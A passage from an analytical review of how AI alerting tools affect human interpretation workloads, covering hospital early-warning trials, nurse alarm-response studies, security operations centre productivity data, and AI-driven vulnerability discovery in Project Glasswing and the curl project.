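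The CONCERN trial required even less of staff. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 hospital units in the northeastern United States, half to the system and half to usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The software looked for patterns in nurses' records rather than abnormal blood tests or heart rates, because a worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes than the rules require. It displayed a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, updated every hour and visible to every nurse and doctor on the team. The icon did not interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help.

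In effect, the system passed on to doctors an interpretation that nurses had already made. This comes close to Herbert Simon's condition for saving attention, since the software condenses many notes into one colour. In earlier work, Rossetti and colleagues found that it predicted deterioration up to 42 hours sooner than other systems. In the trial, the risk of death was 36% lower in units with the icon, while unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch translates into one death avoided for every 250 patients.

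That count could leave out some deaths, because the analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event. Someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Units with the icon had 84 fewer deaths as a first event (181 against 265) and 128 more unplanned transfers (505 against 377), although they also treated more patients. Earlier transfers may well have saved lives, as Rossetti and colleagues argue, but some patients in units with the icon could have died after a transfer. The trial also ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, and patients moved between units with and without the icon. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 randomised trials, reports that a later correction changed the trial's ratio for length of stay from 0.914 to 0.96, a smaller effect.

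### Trials in which the alerts changed little

*Predicting Patient Deterioration*, another review, includes a randomised trial in which accurate alerts also made no difference. Bailey and colleagues published it in 2013, with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The software was good at identifying patients who would later die or need intensive care, and it sent the alerts to the nurse manager. Flagged patients died or went to intensive care just as often as those in the control group, whose alerts nobody received. Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent alerts to a rapid-response team instead. Their patients went home sooner, but deaths and intensive-care admissions did not fall. Escobar and colleagues, who report these results, praise the trial's rigour and note that it was much smaller than their own study.

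In a trial that Keim-Malpass and colleagues published in 2026, some beds had a display showing the patient's predicted risk and others did not. Clinicians moved patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the display, which spoiled the comparison. The trial found no improvement in outcomes, though the clinicians' behaviour suggests they found the display useful.

Yin and colleagues pooled the trials outside intensive care and counted deaths in hospital or within 30 days. They report odds ratios, where a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than under standard care.

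| Type of system | Odds ratio for death | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to patient records | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
| Statistical or machine-learning prediction | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

Every interval ranges from a large benefit to serious harm. The first row depends on a single trial, in which Downing and colleagues (2019) tested an alert for severe sepsis. Yin and colleagues had to reconstruct that trial's death counts from rounded percentages. The trials that compared continuous monitoring directly with standard care had 927 participants in total, about 11% of the 8,262 needed for a firm answer on deaths.

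This table excludes the three large studies that found fewer deaths, because SCREEN counted deaths up to 90 days, CONCERN included intensive-care units, and Kaiser's rollout was not a randomised trial. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN in a secondary analysis, the figure for fixed rules became 0.86, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.41. The small trials are therefore weak evidence that alerts do nothing, and the large studies are better evidence that some alerts help.

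Studies without randomisation show more favourable results for alerts, but some of the improvement may have happened anyway. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 22 studies, only one of them randomised, and found that the risk of death was about a fifth lower with alerts. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of 292 Australian hospitals in which death rates were already falling before a rapid-response system was introduced.

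### Does benefit depend on reserved staff?

If interpretation is the bottleneck, alerts should help most where somebody has time set aside to read them. Five of the studies describe the recipients in enough detail to compare them.

| Study | Who received the alerts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurses, then a rapid-response nurse with no regular patients | 16% lower among flagged patients |
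| SCREEN | The patient's own nurses and doctors, who had to acknowledge them | Lower |
| Rossetti and colleagues | Everyone on the care team, as a coloured icon | 36% lower, counting first events only |
| Kollef and colleagues | A rapid-response team | No difference |
| Bailey and colleagues | A nurse manager | No difference |

Reserved staff do not seem to be necessary, because two trials found fewer deaths without them. A dedicated team may not be sufficient either, since Kollef and colleagues sent their alerts to one and found no measurable reduction in deaths. In all three studies with fewer deaths, the alert reached the patient's own doctor, through a nurse's call, a compulsory acknowledgement or an icon on the doctor's patient list. This pattern fits the table slightly better, but it is a guess made after seeing the results, and five studies with different patients and software cannot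 establish it. A proper test would give every ward the same alert but only half of them reserved readers. Yin and colleagues found no trial that compared complete arrangements of this kind.

The closest evidence comes from emergency departments. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 598 sepsis patients, in which the software flagged the patient in the electronic record and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai trial of a machine-learning alert, the median fell only from 50 minutes to 46, but that hospital was already much faster. The first trial's larger gain might be due to the pharmacist, or to there being more delay to remove. Yin and colleagues combined the two trials and could not show that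 alerts speed up antibiotic treatment in general.

Many alerts go unanswered when staff don't have to read them. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 35,627 ward admissions, of which 2,906 triggered an alert. Staff could ignore the alerts, and they reassessed or treated only 48.4% of the flagged patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among these patients as among the other flagged patients (1.06% against 2.07%). But clinicians chose which patients to attend to, and they may have passed over some for reasons that also affected the outcome. The study is therefore better evidence of how often staff respond than of what responding achieves.

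### Eight tickets at a university security centre

Unlike the hospital trials, which measure outcomes but not time, the small test mentioned earlier measured only time. Banstola and colleagues at the University of South Florida timed their AI agent on eight tickets at a university security centre. Two of them split the tickets and alternated whether the manual or the agent pass came first. The team reports an average time saving of about 40%. Their published times give a saving of 36% in total time, or 30% when the savings on each ticket are averaged. The average reaches 40% only if one leaves out the single ticket on which the agent's pass was slower.

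The order made a great deal of difference.

| Order of the two passes | Average by hand | Average with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15:54 | 6:56 | 56% |
| With the agent first (4 tickets) | 10:24 | 9:59 | 4% |

A manual pass took 15:54 on average when it came first and 10:24 when it came second, so familiarity with the ticket saved about five and a half minutes. With the agent, it saved about three. The 56% time saving measured when the manual pass came first is therefore too high, because the researcher already knew the ticket when using the agent. When the agent went first, the researcher had that advantage in the manual pass, so the 4% saving is too low.

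Comparing first passes with first passes and second passes with second passes gives a figure in between. The agent was 37% faster on first passes (9:59 against 15:54) and 33% faster on second passes (6:56 against 10:24). Each comparison sets four tickets against four different ones, so one hard ticket can shift the result. Eight times can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. When the first-pass times are ranked from fastest to slowest, only two of those divisions favour the agent as strongly as the real one. Chance alone would therefore produce so clear an advantage about 3% of the time, or 6% counting equally clear results against the agent. This is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that chance decided which tickets went into which group, and the researchers alternated them instead. The published table also does not show which researcher handled which ticket, and one of them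 may work faster.

Ticket 6, the slow one, contained encoded network traffic that the basic decoding tools could not read, so the researcher had to work it out from experience. The agent's pass took 14:47, and the later manual pass took 10:21 because the researcher already knew how to do it. Banstola and colleagues reasonably attribute this difference to the order of the passes. But human interpretation took up most of the time on this ticket, and the agent could not shorten it. Tickets like this limit the break-even growth, which is 1.55 for all the tickets together, 1.04 for one half of the table and 2.3 for the other.

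The test shows that an agent can gather the evidence for real tickets, and that it probably saves time for people who know it well. Banstola and colleagues say their numbers are too few and their own role too large for firm conclusions. Analysts who did not build the tool may save less, since those using AI in the randomised trial mentioned earlier worked only 22 to 26% faster. The researchers timed whole tickets, so their figures do not separate reading logs from thinking about them. They illustrated the quality of the agent's verdicts with two cases, one of which it got wrong at first, and did not score all eight. The test also did not include a next ticket, so they could not observe whether an analyst with six spare minutes would think longer or pick up more work.

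### Trials fix the number of demands

The hospital trials have a version of that last limitation. Their designers chose an alert rule in advance and compared wards that had it with wards that did not. Kaiser's threshold, for example, kept alerts to roughly one a day for every 35 patients. The tempo prediction concerns what managers do later, when they notice the free hours and add monitors, detection rules or patients. A trial that holds the rule constant excludes that decision, so it can show that an organisation has gained time but not whether the organisation will keep it.

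Even under a fixed rule, better sensing can create more work for the people who respond. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital before and after software began sending abnormal vital signs directly to a rapid-response team. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, or by 22% per patient, since there were slightly more patients after the change. More notifications led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways, and deaths fell from 173 to 147. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the extra notifications seem to have been useful. Unless each response took about 23% less time, however, the team spent more hours responding than before.

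The trials were long enough to count deaths, but an organisation might take longer to redraw its staffing plans around a new tool. In SCREEN, the first wards had the alerts for 18 months and the last for only two months. CONCERN ran for a year at each of its two hospital systems. Managers also have less reason to redraw those plans while half of their wards are waiting for the tool or working without it.

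Randomising individual teams also hides outside pressure. If one newsroom in a trial gets a faster alert tool, its competitors still work at their old speed and its clients expect no more than before. Once every newsroom has the tool, deadlines get shorter, as they have for financial headlines. An experiment that gives the tool to half the desks of one agency would measure the time saved but not how much deadlines shorten.

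*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of alerts in several South Korean hospitals. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software. Yin and colleagues want future trials to report alert burden, workload, how long staff take to reach the bedside and how often an alert changes a decision, as well as deaths. Those measurements would show whether staff gained time for interpretation during the trial. To test the tempo prediction, researchers would also have to randomise whole organisations, leave managers free to change the number of alerts, and track staff hours for several years. A security centre could probably do this more easily than a hospital, because it can change its alert volume without putting patients at risk.

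## Alarm and response records from wards and security centres

Hospitals and security centres also keep routine records, such as monitor logs, video, and the times at which staff open and close incidents. Unlike trial data, these records come from places where managers can add alerts freely and staff can ignore them. But nobody assigned the alerts or tools at random, so the effects of a busy shift, a sicker patient or a bigger budget can look like those of an alarm or AI.

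### Two video studies of nurses in Philadelphia

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia twice filmed nurses at work and matched the video with the logs of the bedside monitors. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured the time from an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door. They timed only alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. A message on the nurse's phone gave the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to go and look to find out what the alarm meant. The results of a larger study appear in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) and in the hospital's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

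| | 2015 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Intensive care and a general ward | One medical unit |
| Nurses and patients | 36 and 40 | 38 and 100 |
| Hours of video | 210 | 551 |
| Alarms | 5,070 | 11,745 |
| Alarms that needed action | 12.9% in intensive care, 1.0% on the ward | 50 alarms, or 0.4% |
| Median response | 3.3 minutes in intensive care, 9.8 on the ward | 10.4 minutes, adjusted |
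| After many recent non-actionable alarms | Slower | No difference |

The 2015 percentages cover the 2,445 alarms about a patient's condition and leave out equipment faults. In intensive care, 87.1% of these alarms needed no action. More accurate monitors would have removed only a minority of those, because 75.6% of the intensive care alarms correctly showed the patient's state. On the ward, 99.0% needed no action, and most of the alarms were false.

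In the 2015 study, nurses took longer to respond when the same patient's monitor had recently raised many non-actionable alarms. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms in the previous two hours, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the estimates were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes. The raw ward times are less regular, with a lower median after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8). The slowdown came from the slowest quarter of responses, which took more than 57 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with more than about 18 after fewer than 30. In the group with 80 or more, that quarter contains only about 15 alarms.

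The 2017 study found no effect of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Other circumstances made a large difference, according to Healio.

| Circumstance | Minutes | Compared with | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two | 10.6 |
| Less than a year of experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed action | 5.5 | They had not | 10.7 |
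| Patient on the complex-care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Other alarms | 10.4 |

### What remains of alert fatigue

The 2015 sample was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or the severity of patients' illness, and Bonafide and colleagues warned that such factors might explain the slowdown. In the larger sample, which allowed more adjustment, the slowdown disappeared. A likely reason is that a stream of alarms often coincides with something else that delays a nurse, such as a second demanding patient. The question remains open for intensive care, where the 2015 slowdown was clearest, because the 2017 study did not film there. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) describes a study of adult surgical patients in which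 nurses responded more slowly to the quarter of patients with the most alarms (57.6 seconds, against 45.4 for those with the fewest), but exposure to false alarms made no difference.

There is therefore little evidence of alert fatigue, meaning slower responses caused by useless alarms, after only two hours of exposure on wards. Months of exposure might still slow responses. Nurses with at least a year of experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones, and they had had time to learn that hardly any alarm needs action. If they still reach the serious cases quickly, they are showing good judgement, not fatigue. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports an average response time of under one minute for alarms that needed action, which the lead researcher took as a sign of skill. But that average comes from only 50 alarms, and some of them may count as actionable partly because a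 nurse arrived quickly and did something.

The nurses could not have checked every alarm. The monitors in the 2017 study averaged 21 alarms per patient per hour. At one minute per alarm, a nurse with three such patients would need more than 60 minutes in every hour. Bonafide and colleagues think nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening, which amounts to triage before anyone has seen the patient.

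Patient load had the clearest connection with staff response time, so giving each nurse fewer patients might bring nurses to the bedside sooner, although nurses with a single patient often have the sickest one and would hurry anyway. Removing useless alarms spares nurses interruptions, but the 2017 results give no reason to expect faster responses from it. Among primary-care clinicians in New York who received computer reminders, the number of patients they saw did not affect how often they accepted a reminder. Such a reminder concerns the patient the clinician is already seeing, whereas a nurse has to leave one patient to answer another's alarm.

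More recent records from emergency departments suggest that staff still respond quickly to the most severe alarms when alarms become more frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm on the monitor and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. The researchers estimated that 250 more alarms an hour, roughly the difference between early morning and afternoon, would delay confirmation of severe alarms by two seconds and of less severe alarms by about 50. These times measure how long staff took to acknowledge an alarm, not how long they thought about it, and the researchers could not separate true alarms from false ones.

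### Which measures reduced alarms

The 2016 review found eight studies of practical ways to reduce alarms. In a randomised trial in a recovery unit, staff lowered the blood-oxygen limit that triggers an alarm from 90% to 85%, and alarms fell by 61%. But the rate of real low-oxygen episodes lasting more than a minute was 6%, compared with 2% at the usual limit. The researchers calculated that a 15-second delay before the alarm sounded would have removed about as many alarms, but staff would have noticed sudden severe drops later. Changing the electrodes on patients' skin every day was associated with 46% fewer alarms per bed. Disposable wires reduced alarms about loose or failed connections by 29% but did not reduce alarms caused by interference.

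Five of the eight studies combined several measures, so it is impossible to tell which ones worked. A children's ward cut alarms from 180 to 40 per patient per day by adjusting limits, using delays, changing electrodes and taking patients off monitors promptly, and it missed no acute deterioration. Another hospital monitored the blood oxygen of every patient on a ward, but wide limits and delays kept alarms to four per patient per day. Emergency rescues there fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care roughly halved. The evidence is thin, because only four of the eight studies met the reviewers' standard for a low risk of bias and every study took place in a single hospital.

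Records from 2025 and 2026 support two of these measures but do not test them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but also delayed every real alarm by half a minute. In the Swedish emergency departments, about 85% of alarms came from faulty signals such as loose sensors, which better attachment could prevent. Staff also told Johansson and colleagues why monitor use grows. A junior doctor said that connecting a patient is easy and feels safe, while disconnecting one takes "a more active decision".

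The studies in the review counted alarms and harm to patients but not nurses' hours, so they cannot show whether a quieter ward gave anyone more time to interpret the remaining alarms.

### A better sepsis model that still raises mostly false alerts

Replacing fixed limits with a predictive model does not remove the problem of rare events. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of rating a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing. Past research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive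 model* found that, at the usual alert threshold, the first version caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were right.

In 100 hospital stays, about seven patients had sepsis. Epic's model raised alerts on nearly 20 patients, as MedCity News (2021) reported, and only about two of those alerts were right. Doctors learned little new from these alerts, since the model identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis they had missed. Epic had reported much better results. One of the Michigan researchers said the company's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

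Epic has since released a second version, which ranks patients far better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported scores of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 hospital stays. But few of its alerts were right, the alert burden was high, and results varied widely between hospitals. In a separate test, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, compared with 12% in a test of the first version that used different hospitals and thresholds.

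The 14.5% figure understates the burden on staff because it counts each hospital stay once, while the model keeps producing new predictions for the same patient and staff have to deal with them one at a time. Counted per prediction, the ranking score was only 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. If a nurse needed five minutes to check each alert, it would take more than two hours of checking to find one real case. Kaiser could assign these checks to its remote nurses, but a ward without them would have to take the time from other work.

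### Incident times after SOCs adopted AI

Microsoft can see when its customers' analysts open and close incidents, which gives it records from many security operations centres. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) uses these records to study Security Copilot, an AI assistant that summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts, writes log searches and suggests responses. All three authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the tool.

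One study matched 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, and compared how *mean time to resolution*, the average time from opening an incident to closing it, changed in the two groups between March and August 2024. Three months after adoption, it was 30.13% lower than the comparison group's record would predict, a saving of about 17 minutes per incident from a starting average of 58. Adopters were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, but either difference could easily be chance. The third-month result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0487), and its standard error implies a true saving anywhere between almost nothing and about half.

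Copilot may not have caused the fall in average closing time. A SOC may buy it because its budget has grown, and the same budget may pay for more analysts, more training or other software. Bono and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown cause. They add that the organisations with the most to gain are the most likely to buy Copilot, so others should expect smaller gains. The average also leaves out incidents that took longer than 12 hours to close and those that nobody closed. By an industry estimate they cite, the unclosed ones could be as many as 67%. If AI helped analysts close the easy incidents first, the average would fall while the hard ones stayed open.

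*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up Microsoft study covering 378 adopters, found that adoption was associated with 22.88% fewer alerts per incident, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that analysts stopped attacks earlier. Adopters were also 68.44% less likely to reopen an incident. Analysts who reopen an incident probably closed it on a wrong verdict, so this figure comes closest to measuring the quality of interpretation. However, it excludes organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. When the researchers included them, the reduction shrank to 18.9% and was no longer statistically significant, and the reduction in alerts per incident fell to 13.12%. A team can also reopen fewer incidents because it has no time to review old ones.

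In the same study, adopters took 18.38% less time to decide whether a warning pointed to a real data leak. Under the reallocation prediction, the time spent on this kind of interpretation should rise per item, but here it fell. The figure does not show whether analysts judged as carefully as before.

### What analysts ask AI to do

In a field study, Singh and colleagues collected 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to a language model over ten months. According to a summary by Banstola and colleagues, the analysts mainly used the model to make sense of raw technical records and to write more clearly, and they made the decisions themselves. The query log does not show how long the analysts would have needed without the model, or how they used any time they saved.

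At the university security centre, analysts other than the researchers could use the AI agent during the last four months of the fieldwork. In more than 90% of cases, they reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. Banstola and colleagues attribute this to the agent presenting its evidence in the same form as a manual investigation, which made it quick to check. Automation bias would also produce a high rate of reuse, and *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) includes over-reliance among the concerns raised in interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, but the comparison relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took.

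### Elapsed time and effort

The Microsoft figures measure *elapsed time*, the time on the clock between two events. *Effort* is the time a person spends working on the case. An analyst who opens an incident, works on it for 18 minutes and waits 40 for a colleague to reply has an elapsed time of 58 minutes. Suppose AI cuts this to 40 minutes. Very different uses of the analyst's time fit that result:

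| Minutes | Before AI | More interpretation | Same interpretation | Less interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretation | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Waiting or doing other work | 40 | 26 | 32 | 36 |
| Elapsed time | 58 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The manager's report would show a fall of about 30% in all three cases, so faster closing is not evidence that more time went to interpretation. The records also start when an analyst opens an incident, so they leave out the hours it spent in the queue, where spare capacity has most of its effect.

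SOCs have no agreed way to fill this gap. Casoria and colleagues call measuring SOC performance an open problem and note that no single standard decides which measures a SOC should use. One widely used framework for assessing SOC maturity lists 100 measures. Its time measures include the time from detection to the start of triage, from the start to the end of analysis, and from identifying an incident to handing it over to the response team. All of these are elapsed times, and none separates out the minutes an analyst spent thinking. "MTTR" means mean time to *respond* in that framework and mean time to *resolution* in Microsoft's study, with different start and end points, so two SOCs' MTTR figures may not be comparable.

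Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small number tested a system in a working security operations centre (SOC). They recommend that researchers evaluating language models measure the change in investigation time with human participants. Such measurement takes a lot of labour. In Philadelphia, for example, a physician had to review 4,674 alarms on video to establish which ones nurses needed to act on. A SOC could record which task each analyst is working on with less work, but analysts may object to software that watches them.

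### How long intruders stay undetected

Security firms also publish the median time between an intrusion and its discovery, which partly reflects sensing but does not measure effort. The rise from 11 days to 14 in Mandiant's cases, mentioned earlier, is poor evidence that defenders' sensing got worse. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) shows that organisations got better at noticing intrusions themselves, finding the evidence first in 52% of cases, up from 43%. Mandiant attributes the longer median to a change in the attackers, since more of the cases involved spies and disguised North Korean workers, who try to stay hidden. A shorter median would likewise be poor evidence that AI had improved sensing.

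Attackers who used BRICKSTORM, a program that hides on network equipment where detection software cannot run, stayed for 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. The records of how such an intrusion began are therefore often gone by the time anybody notices it, and having more time to interpret the evidence does not recover them.

Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because a second criminal group may take over the access within seconds. The advice is sensible for any single alert, but it means teams must deal immediately with alerts they could once hold or drop. A SOC that follows it needs either more review capacity or software that isolates the affected machine before an analyst has read the alert.

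## AI-found software flaws and the people who must check them

Searching software for security flaws is another kind of sensing. In 2026, AI made it much easier within a few months, while people still did most of the checking. This allows a rough before-and-after comparison, but there is no control group, and growing interest in finding flaws over the same period could explain part of the change.

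A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private data or take over a machine. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. A few *maintainers*, often unpaid, look after each project. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, notes that PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, depends on a small number of volunteers. Someone who finds a vulnerability usually reports it privately to the maintainers. They work out whether it is real and how serious it is (interpretation), then write and release a patch (response). Most confirmed vulnerabilities also get a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

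### Project Glasswing, from candidate to patch

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or run critical software, access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results of that scan up to 22 May.

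| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the model found, all severities | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed and real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Assessed and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

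Six outside security firms did nearly all the assessing. They reproduced each flaw and reassessed its severity. Whoever reported a confirmed flaw checked for an existing fix, then wrote a detailed report for the maintainers. By 22 May the assessors had worked through 28% of the serious candidates, and 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Nine in ten of the candidates they assessed were real, so real flaws caused most of the overload. Intrusion detectors and sepsis models, by contrast, raise mostly false alerts.

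Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. By convention, developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that period still lay ahead. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers also already had too much to do. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. The average elapsed time to patch a high or critical flaw was two weeks.

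Later figures test the first reason. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first totals for flaws of all severities, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
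| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The 90-day disclosure window for flaws reported by 22 May had ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws in that group, they would cover only 39% of it. The window therefore explains only part of the shortfall, although the count may omit unannounced patches. Between the two dates, the models added about 28 candidates for every additional patch.

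Checking fell behind too. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. A month earlier, Anthropic had described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The November dashboard counts only 3,225 reports sent without outside review. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this total and two others fell because Anthropic stopped counting the many reported findings that duplicated its other findings, though maintainers had already spent time reading them.

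### Doubts about the figures

The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the low number of patches was odd. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic says that releasing details before users have installed the patches would help attackers. In the meantime it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that the published details match but cannot show whether the flaw matters.

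In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. At the time, the dashboard counted 421 patches, but the ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so a slow queue also wastes the work of finding a flaw.

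VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 fixed flaws, about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the November ledger. Garrity questions how Anthropic could still report that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. The rate is that high partly because it counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. It measures whether a flaw exists, but a maintainer needs to know whether the flaw is worth spending time on.

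Some of VulnCheck's criticism goes too far. VulnCheck treats the duplicates as flaws that other people found while reports waited, but Anthropic uses the label for repeats of its own findings. The comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings mostly reflects the reporting queue, because maintainers had received reports on only 13% of the findings. Nobody has reconciled the 217 fixes in the ledger with the 629 patches on the dashboard. The doubts weaken Anthropic's claims about severity, but not the conclusion that finding flaws has outpaced fixing them, since both counts of patches are small.

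### curl's two phases

Maintainers seldom publish the security reports they receive, but the developers of curl do. curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. In September 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described how its security team worked in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Seven experienced maintainers handled three or four reports a week. Assessing each report took from several hours to several days and usually involved more than one person.

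In the first phase, worthless reports overloaded the people who had to check them. curl paid for vulnerability reports through a bug bounty, and during 2025 it received a growing number of worthless ones written by AI. Slides from Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one that described a faulty function that did not exist, a crash that did not happen and a debugging session that was invented. curl closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

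The second phase began in March, when curl went back to taking reports through the platform HackerOne. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Worthless reports had almost disappeared. The team confirmed 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Because curl stopped paying rewards at about the same time as AI models improved, it is unclear from its record which change removed the worthless reports. Stenberg's friends on more than two dozen other projects described the same trend, but an informal poll of friends is weak evidence of how common it is.

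Volume kept rising. In April Stenberg forecast close to 50 vulnerabilities for the year, but by November the team had confirmed 81. For several days in one October week, about ten reports arrived each day, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* reported spending most of that week sorting them. Ten a day is about 20 times the rate of September 2025, far more growth than faster reading could offset.

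curl took the whole of July off from vulnerability reports. The maintainers used the time to review waiting contributions, improve documentation and take holidays, and Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The month gives some evidence that the reports had been displacing other work. No emergency occurred, and no company bought a support contract to keep access to the team, although Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited.

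The pause did not last, and in October curl changed its rules. People must now report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit these flaws and that each report would still need as much work as before. The team also raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability and limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, a small flow limit of the kind Naito proposes.

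### Why better reports take more time

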